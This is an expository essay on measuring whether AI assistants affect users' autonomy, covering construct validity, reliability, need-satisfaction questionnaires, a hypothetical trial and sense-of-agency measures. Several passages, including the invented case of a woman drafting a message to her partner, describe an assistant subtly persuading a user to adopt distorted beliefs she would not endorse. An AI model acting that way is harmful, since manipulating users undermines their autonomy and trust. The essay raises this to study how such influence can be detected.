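# Measuring whether AI affects its users' autonomy: which measures are valid and how they fail

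## What user autonomy means and what a valid measure must show

User autonomy is the extent to which people who use a technology act from motives and values that they endorse as their own. Designers of computer systems have cared about a similar idea for decades. In 1985, Ben Shneiderman's rules for interface design advised them to "support internal locus of control", meaning that the user should start and steer what happens. Psychologists study autonomy as a human need, and philosophers study it as a condition of responsibility and consent. AI assistants make the subject more personal, because people use them to draft private messages, weigh up job offers and talk through moral doubts. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI put respect for human autonomy first among its four ethical principles, but there is still no agreement on how to measure it.

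Suppose researchers report that people who used an AI assistant scored higher on autonomy than people who did not. The higher score could mean that the users felt freer, had more options, relied less on their friends, or made choices closer to their values. It could also mean that they liked the product and gave higher ratings on every question. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know what the researchers meant by autonomy and what the participants answered or did.

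### Autonomy and its neighbours

Self-determination theory is a theory of motivation that treats autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with other people) as basic psychological needs. It defines autonomy as volition, which means acting willingly and for reasons one endorses. Help does not reduce autonomy in this sense. A patient acts autonomously when gladly following a doctor's advice, but not when following it under threat.

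Felt autonomy is how autonomous a person says they feel, which can differ from how far their beliefs, choices and actions are their own. Agency concerns causing things. The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and, through them, events. Psychologists divide it into a feeling during the action and a judgement afterwards. Control is the actual power to decide or change what happens, and independence means managing without help.

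Independence, agency and felt autonomy can differ widely in the same person, as an invented case shows. A woman has wondered for weeks whether to move in with her partner. She describes the relationship to an AI assistant, asks for a message that says she wants to wait, and sends the reply unchanged. She has shown little independence, since she wrote none of the message. She has exercised agency, because she informed her partner by sending it. Her felt autonomy is high, because she felt no pressure and was relieved to have the words.

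Her control is harder to judge. She could have edited the message or thrown it away, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation steers an assistant's later behaviour, warns that having the final choice over an AI-made text does not by itself establish control over the action the text carries out. Her autonomy depends on her motive, which the message doesn't show. If she already wanted to wait and the assistant only found the phrasing, the decision was hers. If the assistant heard a one-sided account and spent an hour persuading her that her partner was manipulating her, and she would drop that idea on calmer reflection, she acted on a motive she does not really endorse. She might answer an autonomy questionnaire identically in both cases. Someone who wrote such a message unaided because a parent insisted on it would have independence and full control of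 the wording but very little autonomy.

Real users show similar gaps. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), people whose AI agent had freedom to act depending on the risk involved reported more control than people whose agent had no such freedom, although they had less direct oversight of what it did. One explanation is that people find approving every step tiring. A measure of perceived control would have ranked the first design higher, while a measure of oversight would have ranked it lower. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also describes users who felt they were exploring their own beliefs, while the system's patterns of response could subtly reinforce the beliefs they arrived with.

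### How researchers have used the words

Published research has long mixed these meanings. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 years of human-computer interaction (HCI) research in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* In May 2022, they searched abstracts and keywords in six publication venues for "agency" and "autonomy" and found 207 papers, 169 of them from a single conference. They removed 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy, including one on parrots and one on automatic braking in cars, leaving 161.

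To build a coding scheme, the first author read 77 papers closely, attached 466 distinct codes to passages about agency and autonomy, and grouped the codes into seven categories. The same author then coded all 161 papers. A colleague independently coded 13 of them, chosen at random, and the two resolved their disagreements by discussion. Because the review's counts rest mostly on one reader's judgement, I would trust the broad proportions more than any single number.

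Only 58 of the 161 papers explicitly defined either term. Bennett and colleagues had to infer the meaning from surrounding remarks in another 47, and in 55 it stayed unclear or shifted partway through. Some of the explicit definitions were no clearer. One paper on games, for example, explained autonomy as "a sense of freedom and autonomy to play the game as desired". Bennett and colleagues call the two terms "umbrella constructs", broad words that cover quite different things, so two papers can both report on autonomy and have no finding in common. They want the field to keep the words, since researchers still find other umbrella terms, such as emotion and socio-economic status, useful. But they ask authors to name the aspect they are studying and to work out how the aspects relate. A single study can already do the first, and the review offers four distinctions to help.

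One distinction is between causing events and expressing an identity. Nearly every paper (159) dealt with causation, including 122 on carrying out actions and 99 on making decisions. Only 54 dealt with identity. Of these, 41 considered whether outcomes fit the user's values and goals, which Bennett and colleagues call self-congruence, and 24 considered how technology shapes those values and goals (self-construction). Self-determination theory puts endorsement at the centre of autonomy, but a researcher who borrows a measure from these papers risks measuring causation instead.

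People's experience of autonomy can also differ from what they can actually do. Eighty papers looked only at what people could actually do, 46 only at what they experienced, and 33 at both. In two experiments, researchers used electrical stimulation to move participants' muscles before the participants could react. When the researchers delayed the stimulation slightly, but still delivered it before participants could respond themselves, participants felt more strongly that they had caused the movement, even though they had not started it. In one workplace, the employer gave staff more say over their schedules and decisions, but the change also brought extra stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks.

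Timescale matters because the same action can reduce autonomy over an evening but increase it over a month. For example, people who block their own access to distracting apps give up freedom now to pursue goals they care about more. Of the 161 papers, 13 studied interactions of a few seconds or less, 113 studied episodes of up to a few hours, and 77 studied periods of days or longer, with some covering more than one timescale. None compared outcomes such as well-being, motivation or sense of self before and after a session, or followed them over the long term. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on how months of using an AI assistant affect a person.

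The last distinction is between independence, which 50 papers stressed, and interdependence, the ways in which other people make a person's autonomy possible, which 54 stressed. The choice between them can determine a study's result in advance, because if autonomy means doing without help, any assistant that helps will reduce it.

Two reviews from 2026 take the sorting further. *What Constitutes Experiences of Autonomy in Digital Technology Use?* covers social media, phones, messaging and games, and finds the theory behind much of this work mixed and often weak. It proposes separating control, which depends on the technology, from authenticity, which belongs to the user's experience, and treating the two together as the experience of having one's need for autonomy met. This is easier to apply than four distinctions, and it ties the measure to one theory. But it places authenticity in experience,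 and the woman who came to share the assistant's view of her partner may feel entirely authentic. The scheme suits studies of felt autonomy but leaves open whether users are in fact autonomous.

*AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers on AI systems, from rule-based chatbots to large language models. It sorts the risks to users into four domains: agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, the capacity for relationships, and the making of meaning. Separating autonomy from authorship is useful for measurement. Someone who discovers that an assistant wrote their partner's message may object that the voice was false even if the decision was wholly the partner's own, and a study of autonomy should not count that objection as lost autonomy. The collection is not a survey of autonomy research, however. The reviewers tried "autonomy" as an extra search term but left it out because terms of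 that kind brought in duplicates or irrelevant papers.

### From a score to a conclusion

Once researchers have chosen a meaning of autonomy, they need evidence that their scores track it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended quality, or construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) explains that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. Good evidence that a questionnaire measures autonomy at work therefore does not show that it measures autonomy in conversations with an AI assistant.

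Researchers now usually organise validity evidence by following Kane (2013), whose *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* treats validation as an argument with several steps. Suppose a participant marks 6 out of 7 beside "I felt free to make my own choice". The researchers turn that mark and others into a score, and must justify their scoring rule. They take the score to represent how she would answer similar questions on other occasions. They then extrapolate from her answers to her autonomy in real decisions, and finally someone acts on the result, perhaps by releasing a product. Any step can fail even if the others hold. Studies of autonomy are most vulnerable at the extrapolation step, because careful scoring and consistent answers cannot show that a person who feels free is acting on her own values.

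Peh and colleagues also describe two threats to validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick identified. Construct under-representation means that the measure leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, for example when every question is about the number of options and none is about whether the person endorses the choice. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something else, such as mood or the pleasure of reading fluent prose. The second threat is serious with AI assistants because they produce so much fluent prose.

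Autonomy is a latent variable, a quality that researchers infer from several answers or behaviours because they cannot observe it directly. In the simplest model, person $i$'s answer to question $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\eta_i$ is the person's level of the latent quality, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the question responds to it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer. Two checks follow, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to tests of AI models. Different measures of the same quality should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). If an autonomy score correlates as strongly with satisfaction as with a second autonomy score, it may record little more than general approval of the product.

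Correlations alone do not show that a measure of autonomy is valid. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also requires that the quality being measured exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. An experiment can easily fail this standard if the treatment changes answers to individual questions without acting through the latent quality, a possibility that *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) sets out formally. For example, if an assistant raises answers to "I had several options" by one point and leaves the other four questions unchanged, the five-question average rises by 0.2, but it would be a mistake to call that a rise in autonomy.

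The treatment may also change how people read the questions. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares this to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometres. Someone who has spent weeks with an assistant that lists eight alternatives for each decision may expect more options before agreeing that they "had a real choice". Their score could then fall even though their autonomy hasn't changed.

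Reliability is the share of variation in a score that reflects stable differences and not random error:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of people's true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the error. A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, since people may be very consistent about how much they like a product.

How much reliability a study needs depends on whether it measures a trait or an effect. Measuring a trait means ranking people, for instance to learn whether those with low autonomy turn to AI more often, while measuring an effect means testing whether something shifts the average. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that laboratory tasks that are good for detecting effects are often bad for ranking people. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word,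 and they are slower to name blue ink when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* notes that this slowdown appears even in small samples, but that the size of a person's slowdown on one occasion often doesn't predict its size on the next very well. When an effect is about the same size in nearly everyone, people differ too little to be ranked reliably.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that poor reliability also shrinks observed group differences, contrary to some researchers' conclusion that reliability is irrelevant when comparing groups. But low reliability has two possible causes with opposite effects. People may be much alike (small $\sigma_T^2$), which makes a given shift in the average easier to detect, or the measure may be noisy (large $\sigma_E^2$), which makes the shift harder to detect. A low reliability coefficient alone therefore does not rule a measure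 out for an experiment, but the researchers need to know which cause is responsible.

### An example trial and the claims it could support

In a hypothetical trial, 400 adults spend eight weeks planning personal decisions, such as whether to change jobs or move house. Researchers randomly assign half to use an AI assistant and half to use ordinary web search. At the end, the assistant group has a higher average score on an autonomy questionnaire.

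If the trial ran as planned, random assignment gives the researchers good grounds for saying that the assistant caused the difference in scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such trials go wrong: people in the control group use AI anyway, the developer updates the model midway, or participants drop out. Even without these problems, the trial compares the assistant with web search, so it cannot show how people would have done with no tool at all.

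Noise in the questionnaire could hide a real effect. If the assistant raises autonomy by 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.64, the expected observed effect is $0.30 \times \sqrt{0.64} = 0.24$. With 200 people in each group and no drop-out, the chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% threshold falls from about 85% with a perfect measure to about 67%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, at which the chance falls from about 58% to about 34%. Doubling the number of questions, with new ones as good as the originals, would raise the reliability to 0.78 and recover part of the loss.

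A larger sample would not show which kind of autonomy had changed. The same difficulty arises in a similar real study, *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), where people who used the more elaborate chatbots ended up less committed to their goals and less inclined to act on them. The paper presents this as a reason to protect users' autonomy, which is plausible. But commitment is different from autonomy, and concrete steps may simply have made the goals look like hard work.

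In the invented trial, "the assistant changed autonomy" could stand for at least seven claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| People felt more autonomous while planning | Answers about volition during the sessions, with the same meaning in both groups |
| People felt more autonomous in their lives | Answers about daily life before, during and after the eight weeks |
| People felt more strongly that they caused their decisions | Measures of the sense of agency |
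| People had more control | Records of the options they had and of whether they could revise or refuse a plan |
| People's decisions fitted their values better | Values they stated beforehand, set against what they chose and whether they still endorse it |
| People's beliefs and values remained their own | Tests for influence they did not notice, and conversation records that raters check for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions |
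| People became better at deciding alone | Decisions they make after the researchers withdraw the assistant |

Results for these claims can go in opposite directions within one trial. Participants might feel freer for eight weeks and then make worse decisions on their own. Under self-determination theory, the second result would be a loss of independence or skill, not of autonomy. Researchers should therefore choose their main claim before collecting data and pick a measure that matches it. A good questionnaire may be enough for the claim in the first row, but it would not be enough for the sixth, because people who have adopted a distorted belief without noticing will sincerely report that the belief is theirs.

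## Choosing a questionnaire of felt autonomy

Questionnaires suit claims about how autonomous people feel, and researchers in self-determination theory wrote most of the ones now in use. The theory counts autonomy as a need, which Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) define as a psychological nutrient that people require for adjustment, integrity and growth, rather than a strong wish that varies from person to person. On this view, someone may be glad to let an assistant decide everything and still be worse off for it. These questionnaires therefore measure how much autonomy people experience, not how much they want.

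### Why relying on help can be autonomous

The theory sorts motives by how far people have made them their own. *How Can Students Feel More Vital Amidst Severe Restrictions?* (Martinek, Carmignola and colleagues, 2021) describes the main types. Under external regulation, people act to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Under introjected regulation, they act from internal pressure such as guilt, shame or pride. Under identified regulation, they act because they see the value of the activity, and under intrinsic motivation, because they find it interesting or enjoyable.

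A participant in the example trial could have any of these motives. She might consult the assistant because the researchers pay her to, because she would feel irresponsible if she didn't, because she values careful decisions, or because she enjoys the conversations. Even if she relies on it equally in every case, her reliance is autonomous under the theory only if she values or enjoys what she is doing. Martinek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the lockdowns of spring 2020. Students lost a lot of freedom but could still act autonomously if they understood the reasons for the rules and identified with the goals.

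An item such as "I can plan my life without the assistant" therefore does not belong in an autonomy score, because it measures independence. Researchers who worry about lost skills should measure them separately.

### What the main questionnaires contain

The most widely used instrument is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS), which Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues published in 2015. Its manual lists all 24 items, eight each for autonomy, competence and relatedness (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020, *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*). For each need, four items describe satisfaction and four describe frustration, which makes six subscales. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how true each statement is "at this point in your life".

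The eight autonomy items describe a person's life well, but in a trial of an AI assistant, answers to nearly all of them could change for reasons other than a change in autonomy.

| Autonomy item | Subscale | Another reason the answer might change in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" | Satisfaction | The assistant lists more options |
| "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want" | Satisfaction | The assistant has changed what the user wants |
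| "I feel my choices express who I really am" | Satisfaction | The user has adopted the assistant's description of her |
| "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" | Satisfaction | Faster planning leaves time for a hobby |
| "I feel pressured to do too many things" | Frustration | The user has fewer chores, or the assistant suggests extra ones |
| "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" | Frustration | The week is better organised |
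| "Most of the things I do feel like 'I have to'" | Frustration | A plan turns vague wishes into a to-do list |
| "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do" | Frustration | A busy period at work begins or ends |

The BPNSFS also has versions for particular domains, including work, sport, romantic relationships and space flight, and for single situations and daily diaries. The manual has none for AI assistants. Academics may use the scale freely, but commercial use requires written permission, which matters to a company testing its own product.

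The Index of Autonomous Functioning, which Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan published in 2012, treats autonomy as a lasting disposition. It has 15 items, five each on authorship (whether a person's decisions fit their values), interest-taking (whether they reflect on their own reactions with curiosity) and susceptibility to control (such as doing things to avoid feeling bad about oneself). The index is useful at the start of a trial, for example to test whether reflective people respond differently to an assistant. Eight weeks is a short time to change a disposition, so the index makes a poor main outcome.

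Peters, Calvo and Ryan published METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience) in 2018 as a framework for designers who want to consider psychological needs. It divides a person's experience of technology into six spheres: adopting a product, using its interface, doing a task with it, the wider behaviour it supports, the rest of life, and society. Its questionnaires cover several of these separately. The adoption scale covers why people started using the product. The interface scale covers matters such as whether the product offers useful options and whether it feels intrusive or controlling, while the task and life scales apply the three needs more broadly. A budgeting app might have a flexible interface and still leave its user feeling controlled by her budget, and an average across the spheres would hide that difference.

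*Development and Validation of a Basic Psychological Needs Scale for Technology Use* (Moradbakhti, Leichtmann and Mara, 2024) presents a shorter questionnaire, the BPN-TU. It has twelve items, three each for autonomy, competence, relatedness to other people and relatedness to the technology itself. Researchers insert the product's name into each item. The team began with 85 candidate items and cut them to 24 after interviews with five experts and five laypeople, then to twelve after the first of four studies.

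The four studies had 821 participants. In the first, 355 people watched a video of a banking chatbot. Another 120 wore a powered glove for simulated factory work, 124 played a virtual-reality escape game with an AI voice assistant, and 222 watched a video of a rehabilitation robot. So 577 of the 821, or 70%, rated a technology they had only seen on video. Their answers are evidence about first impressions, and it is unclear how far they apply to someone who has confided in a chatbot for two months.

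The scale's definition of autonomy is a second concern. Moradbakhti and colleagues describe the need for autonomy as "feeling control over one's own decisions and actions", but in self-determination theory autonomy means volition rather than control.

| Instrument | Level and time frame | Original purpose | Best use in the example trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPNSFS, general version | Whole life, at present | Research on well-being across cultures | Claims about autonomy in daily life |
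| BPNSFS, situational or diary version | One situation or day | Research on changing experiences | Claims about planning sessions, after adaptation |
| Index of Autonomous Functioning | The person in general | Research on personality | Describing participants at the start |
| METUX scales | Adoption, interface, task, life | Designing technology for well-being | Locating where a change occurs |
| BPN-TU | Use of one named product | Comparing technologies | A brief check on the experience of the tool |

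### How the instruments would fare in the trial

A score for life as a whole may barely change even if the assistant has a large effect. Suppose the assistant raises people's sense of volition by half a point on the five-point scale, but only while they plan decisions, and that such planning makes up a tenth of what they consider when they rate their lives. The life score then rises by 0.05 points. *Polish Adaptation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* (Kuźma, Szulawski and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 0.79 for autonomy satisfaction among 158 students, so the rise would equal about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial with 200 people in each group would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting it. With the same spread of scores, a questionnaire about planning would almost certainly detect the half-point change.

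Life-level scores can change. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues report a study of 121 students in which need frustration peaked during exams and need satisfaction was highest afterwards. But exams take up most of a student's day, and few people spend that much time planning a house move. The Polish students had no such disruption, and their average autonomy satisfaction was 3.87 at first and 3.81 four weeks later. A null result on a life-level scale is therefore weak evidence that an assistant had no effect on people's autonomy while they were using it.

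Product-level scales have the opposite weakness, because their scores rise readily with anything people like. In the chatbot study, autonomy scores on the BPN-TU correlated at 0.68 with performance expectancy, which includes statements such as "The usage of the Banking Bot increases my effectiveness", and at 0.64 with the intention to use the bot. Moradbakhti and colleagues accept correlations up to 0.85 as compatible with distinct qualities, which is generous, since two measures correlated at 0.85 share 72% of their variance. An assistant that saves time could raise such a score without making users' choices more their own.

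Competence causes a similar problem. Among 272 members of a Polish survey panel, Kuźma and colleagues found that autonomy satisfaction correlated at 0.73 with competence satisfaction but only at -0.34 with autonomy frustration. Random error weakens both correlations. Correcting for this by dividing each by the square root of the product of the two subscales' reliabilities gives about 0.88 and -0.41. So people who said they lived by their own choices were very likely to say they felt capable, but only somewhat less likely to say they felt forced.

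Part of that overlap may be real, because skill gives people more choices and a good life tends to satisfy several needs at once. In the trial, however, an assistant that helps people write better plans could make them feel capable, and that good feeling could raise their scores on the autonomy items. Reporting the two outcomes side by side is safer than trying to correct for this by adjusting the autonomy comparison for competence scores measured at the end of the trial. If competence is one of the ways the assistant increases autonomy, the adjustment would remove part of the effect. It could also introduce bias, because people who feel competent after using an assistant may differ from those who feel competent after using web search.

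None of these instruments is good at detecting influence that users would reject if they understood it. The frustration items of the BPNSFS measure felt pressure, so they might detect an assistant that nags but would miss one that talks the woman from the previous section into distrusting her partner. The interest-taking items of the Index of Autonomous Functioning come closest, because a person who examines her own reactions has some chance of noticing where they came from. But these items measure a habit of reflection, and a person may reflect carefully on a false account of events.

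### Whether frustration is a separate quality

The BPNSFS has separate frustration items because, in theory, frustration is more than a lack of satisfaction. A participant may find comparing mortgages dull without anyone making her do it. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues expect only a moderate negative correlation between the two. Martinek and colleagues found much stronger correlations, from -0.76 to -0.92, between satisfaction and frustration of the same need among 1,849 students at eight universities in Austria and Germany. At -0.92, a person's satisfaction score closely predicts her frustration score once random error is removed.

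Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) analysed eight samples and concluded that the scale probably does not measure need frustration. They think the positive and negative items seem distinct mostly because they are worded in opposite directions. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and some respond differently to negative statements than to positive ones. These habits make answers to the positive items resemble one another, and likewise answers to the negative items, even if all the items concern a single quality. FORRT, an open-science group that catalogues replications, lists one successful replication of the study, by Payne and Schimmack (2025), who conclude that the scale measures three needs, each running from frustrated to satisfied.

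The scale's defenders reply that six factors describe the answers better than three. A factor is an unobserved variable that accounts for the correlations among a set of items. Marsh, Ryan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy* with 1,950 Australian school leaders, surveyed in one or both of two successive years. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is the best value, was 0.991 for their six-factor model and 0.912 for their three-factor model. Kuźma and colleagues also found that six factors fitted better, but by a smaller margin.

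This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if wording makes the positive items cluster, a model with separate positive and negative factors will fit better whether or not frustration is a separate quality. A fairer test compares the six-factor model with one that has three needs plus two wording effects. *The Portuguese Validation of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* (Cordeiro, Paixão and colleagues, 2016) made that comparison with 417 students. The six-factor model did better on a criterion that penalises complexity (645 against 694, where lower is better), but the two were almost level on the comparative fit index (0.95 and 0.94). This result favours treating frustration as a separate quality, but one sample of students is not enough to establish it.

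Marsh and colleagues' correlations partly support both sides. Satisfaction and frustration of the same need correlated at about 0.66 in absolute value when people answered both in the same year. That is far from a perfect correlation, but it is nearly as high as the 0.70 between scores on the same subscale a year apart. Their statistical method also lets each item relate slightly to every factor, which tends to lower the correlations between factors. This may partly explain why Martinek and colleagues' figures are much higher.

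The defenders' best evidence is what each subscale predicts. Among the school leaders, autonomy frustration correlated at 0.49 with burnout, while autonomy satisfaction correlated at -0.35. A critic could answer that burnout questions are also negatively worded, and so share the wording effect. But wording is a weaker explanation for the results on hours worked per week, which correlated at 0.20 with autonomy frustration and only -0.06 with satisfaction. The frustration items do seem to measure something extra, and judging by their wording ("too many things", "a chain of obligations"), a good part of it could be busyness. Being busy doesn't necessarily mean lacking autonomy, since someone can be very busy with work she has chosen and believes in.

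### What this does to a comparison of two groups

A simple model shows why a researcher should care. Let $S$ be a person's satisfaction score and $F$ her frustration score, both measured from the middle of the scale. If both reflect one quality $\eta$, plus a tendency $m$ to agree with statements, then

$$S = \eta + m + e_S, \qquad F = -\eta + m + e_F,$$

where $e_S$ and $e_F$ are random errors. Half the difference between the scores is

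$$\frac{S-F}{2} = \eta + \frac{e_S - e_F}{2}.$$

Subtracting frustration scores from satisfaction scores reduces the bias from a general tendency to agree. Suppose the assistant group has grown used to clicking "yes" and now agrees with every item a little more. Their satisfaction and frustration scores would both rise, but the combined score would stay the same if the tendency affected both sets of items equally. If it affected them unequally, some bias would remain. A researcher who collected only the satisfaction items would mistake the rise for a gain in autonomy.

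Combining the subscales also reduces noise. If each has a reliability of 0.80 and they correlate at -0.92 apart from error, the combined score has a reliability of about 0.88. But a score that tests whether the assistant reduced frustration by more than it raised satisfaction has a reliability of only about 0.24. The subscales share nearly all their true variation, so that score is mostly error. Even with a correlation of -0.76, its reliability would be 0.49. A significant rise in satisfaction and a significant fall in frustration are also not two independent findings.

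Low reliability in the autonomy items can also hide a real gain in autonomy. *From the Basic Psychological Needs Satisfaction to Intrinsic Motivation* (Vergara-Morales and Del Valle, 2021) reports results from giving the BPNSFS to 580 first-year students in Chile. The reliability of the satisfaction items was 0.61 for autonomy, 0.77 for competence and 0.75 for relatedness. If an assistant truly raised both autonomy and competence by 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores, a trial with these reliabilities and 200 people per group would have about a 65% chance of detecting the gain in autonomy and a 75% chance of detecting the gain in competence. A team that detected only the gain in competence might conclude that the assistant doesn't improve autonomy, even though it raised both equally.

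The Chilean students' scores also had little room to rise. Their average satisfaction across the three needs was 6.03 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.59. When most people answer near the top, the items cannot separate them well, which may be one reason for the low reliability. An assistant could also lower such scores much more easily than raise them. The BPN-TU has only three autonomy items, and their reliability was 0.90 with the chatbot video but 0.66 with the powered glove. Researchers should therefore estimate reliability with their own product and participants and treat the published figure as a rough guide.

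Research on trust in AI has already faced similar problems. Its most common trust questionnaire dates from 2000 and was designed for automation, and many researchers simply replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The single trust score originally proposed fitted the answers poorly, and only a model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted acceptably. However, the seven trust items are worded positively and the five distrust items negatively, so wording could again explain some of the split. Researchers who put an AI product's name into an autonomy scale should expect similar problems and check the scale's structure again before they rely on the original scoring.

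### A procedure for choosing

1. **Write the claim as a sentence with a place and a period in it.** For the example trial it might be: "While planning decisions over the past week, people in the assistant group acted more willingly and for reasons they endorsed." This calls for an adapted situational scale. The general BPNSFS can serve as a second outcome, for the claim about daily life.

2. **Read every autonomy item against the product.** Ask what else could change the answer, as in the table of BPNSFS items above. Items about workload are a poor choice for a tool that saves time. If only one or two suitable items remain, choose another scale.

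3. **Find out who answered the scale during its validation.** They should have used a comparable product for a comparable time, in the same language. A title that mentions generative AI is no substitute. A scale validated on students who watched a chatbot demonstration has told its makers little about people who use one every day.

4. **Adapt the wording once, for both groups.** Items about "the assistant" make no sense to people using web search, and items about "the tool" may bring different things to mind in each group. "When I planned this decision, I felt free to choose what I wanted" works for both. Ask a few people from the intended population to think aloud as they answer it.

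5. **Test whether the scale can tell autonomy from usefulness.** Build two versions of the assistant that give equally good information, one of which pushes users towards a particular option. In a pilot study, autonomy scores should be lower with the pushy version, while competence scores should be about the same. If both fall together, the scale may be recording how much people like the product. If neither falls, it may be missing pressure altogether, or the pushing may have been too gentle to notice.

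6. **Fix the score before the trial starts.** The BPNSFS manual permits several scoring methods, and a team that tries them all can usually find one that suits it. A sensible main outcome is the average of the autonomy satisfaction items and the reversed frustration items. The team should also publish the result for each half and each item, so that readers can see whether the whole change comes from "too many things".

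7. **Set the sample size using the reliability found in the pilot.** If the four satisfaction items reach only 0.61, the trial needs about 64% more people than it would with an error-free measure, or 328 per group instead of 200. Adding four equally good items would raise the reliability to about 0.76 and cut the number to roughly 264. Four more questions cost far less than 128 more participants.

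## Measuring the sense of agency with ratings and time judgements

A person can fully endorse a decision and still feel that someone else made it. Need-satisfaction scales do not separate endorsing a decision from feeling that one caused it, so a study needs another kind of measure to show that people had a stronger sense of causing their decisions. Researchers either ask people to rate how much they caused something or infer their sense of agency from small errors in how they perceive the consequences of their actions. Ratings capture the judgement of agency, while the perceptual errors are supposed to reveal the feeling of agency, which people may be unable to report.

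### Ratings and the effect of doing well

A typical rating concerns a single event. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had people press a key that produced a tone and then rate on a nine-point scale how confident they felt that their key presses had produced it. Such questions take seconds to answer and suit almost any task. The Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal and colleagues published in 2017, measures much more broadly how far people feel in control of their mind, body and immediate environment. A broad score may describe participants at the start of a trial, but it could reveal little about a particular decision. Dewey and Knoblich also measured locus of control, a person's general belief about how far they control what happens to them. Among their 78 participants, it had almost no correlation with the ratings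 of the tones.

Ratings of particular events have a different weakness because they tend to rise when things go well. Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people credited themselves with improvements produced by computer assistance, even when they knew about the assistance. This is a serious problem for research on AI assistants, which are meant to improve outcomes.

Ease of use may have a similar effect. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022), 42 people played a three-minute shooting game three times, firing by pressing a button, tapping a touchpad or tapping their own forearm. An earlier experiment, using the time judgements described below, had indicated a stronger sense of agency with the forearm than with the button. In the game, however, players rated the two about the same on two questions about control, and rated the button about 10%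 higher on the third, about how much control they felt. They also found the button easier to use, and hit 96% of the targets with it, against 92% with the forearm.

Bergström and colleagues conclude that other parts of the experience influenced how much control players felt. Their evidence is suggestive but weak. Players with higher hit rates reported more control, but the correlation was only 0.22. The p-value of 0.015 is about what we would expect if the analysis counted each player's three scores as independent observations. With 42 independent observations, it would be about 0.16.

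The higher ratings may also have been partly accurate. In a reaction test before the game, about 8% of responses with the arm failed to register in time, compared with about 2% with the button. Players have more control over a button that fires when they want it to, so a link between performance and ratings does not by itself show that the ratings are wrong.

A better test varies the quality of the result while holding the user's influence constant. For the example trial, researchers could pilot four versions of the assistant. Two would base the plan on the participant's stated priorities, and two would use a plan fixed in advance, although the conversation would look the same. In each pair, one version would produce a good plan and the other a mediocre one. If good plans raise the ratings nearly as much as real influence does, a higher rating in the assistant group may only mean that its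 plans were better.

### How temporal binding works

Researchers turned to time perception partly to avoid biases in self-reports. In 2002, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras described temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer in time than they were. When people pressed a key voluntarily and heard a tone shortly afterwards, they perceived the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier. When the movement was involuntary, the shifts reversed. Haggard named the effect "intentional binding", and many researchers have since treated more binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

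Coyle, Moore and colleagues, in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), brought the method to human-computer interaction. Their participants watched a Libet clock, a small dial whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and reported where the hand was pointing when something happened. The method needs four blocks of trials:

1. **Action baseline.** The participant presses a button whenever she likes and nothing follows. She reports when she pressed it.
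2. **Action active.** She presses the button, which causes a beep 250 milliseconds (ms) later. She again reports when she pressed it.
3. **Outcome baseline.** The computer beeps without any press. She reports when she heard the beep.
4. **Outcome active.** She presses the button, the beep follows, and she reports when she heard it.

In each trial, the error is the reported time minus the actual time, so a positive error means that the person perceived the event as late. These are the average errors of the 18 participants whom Coyle and colleagues analysed:

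| Event reported | Baseline error | Active error | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | -4.10 ms | 2.71 ms | 6.81 ms later |
| Beep | 16.46 ms | -19.64 ms | 36.10 ms earlier |

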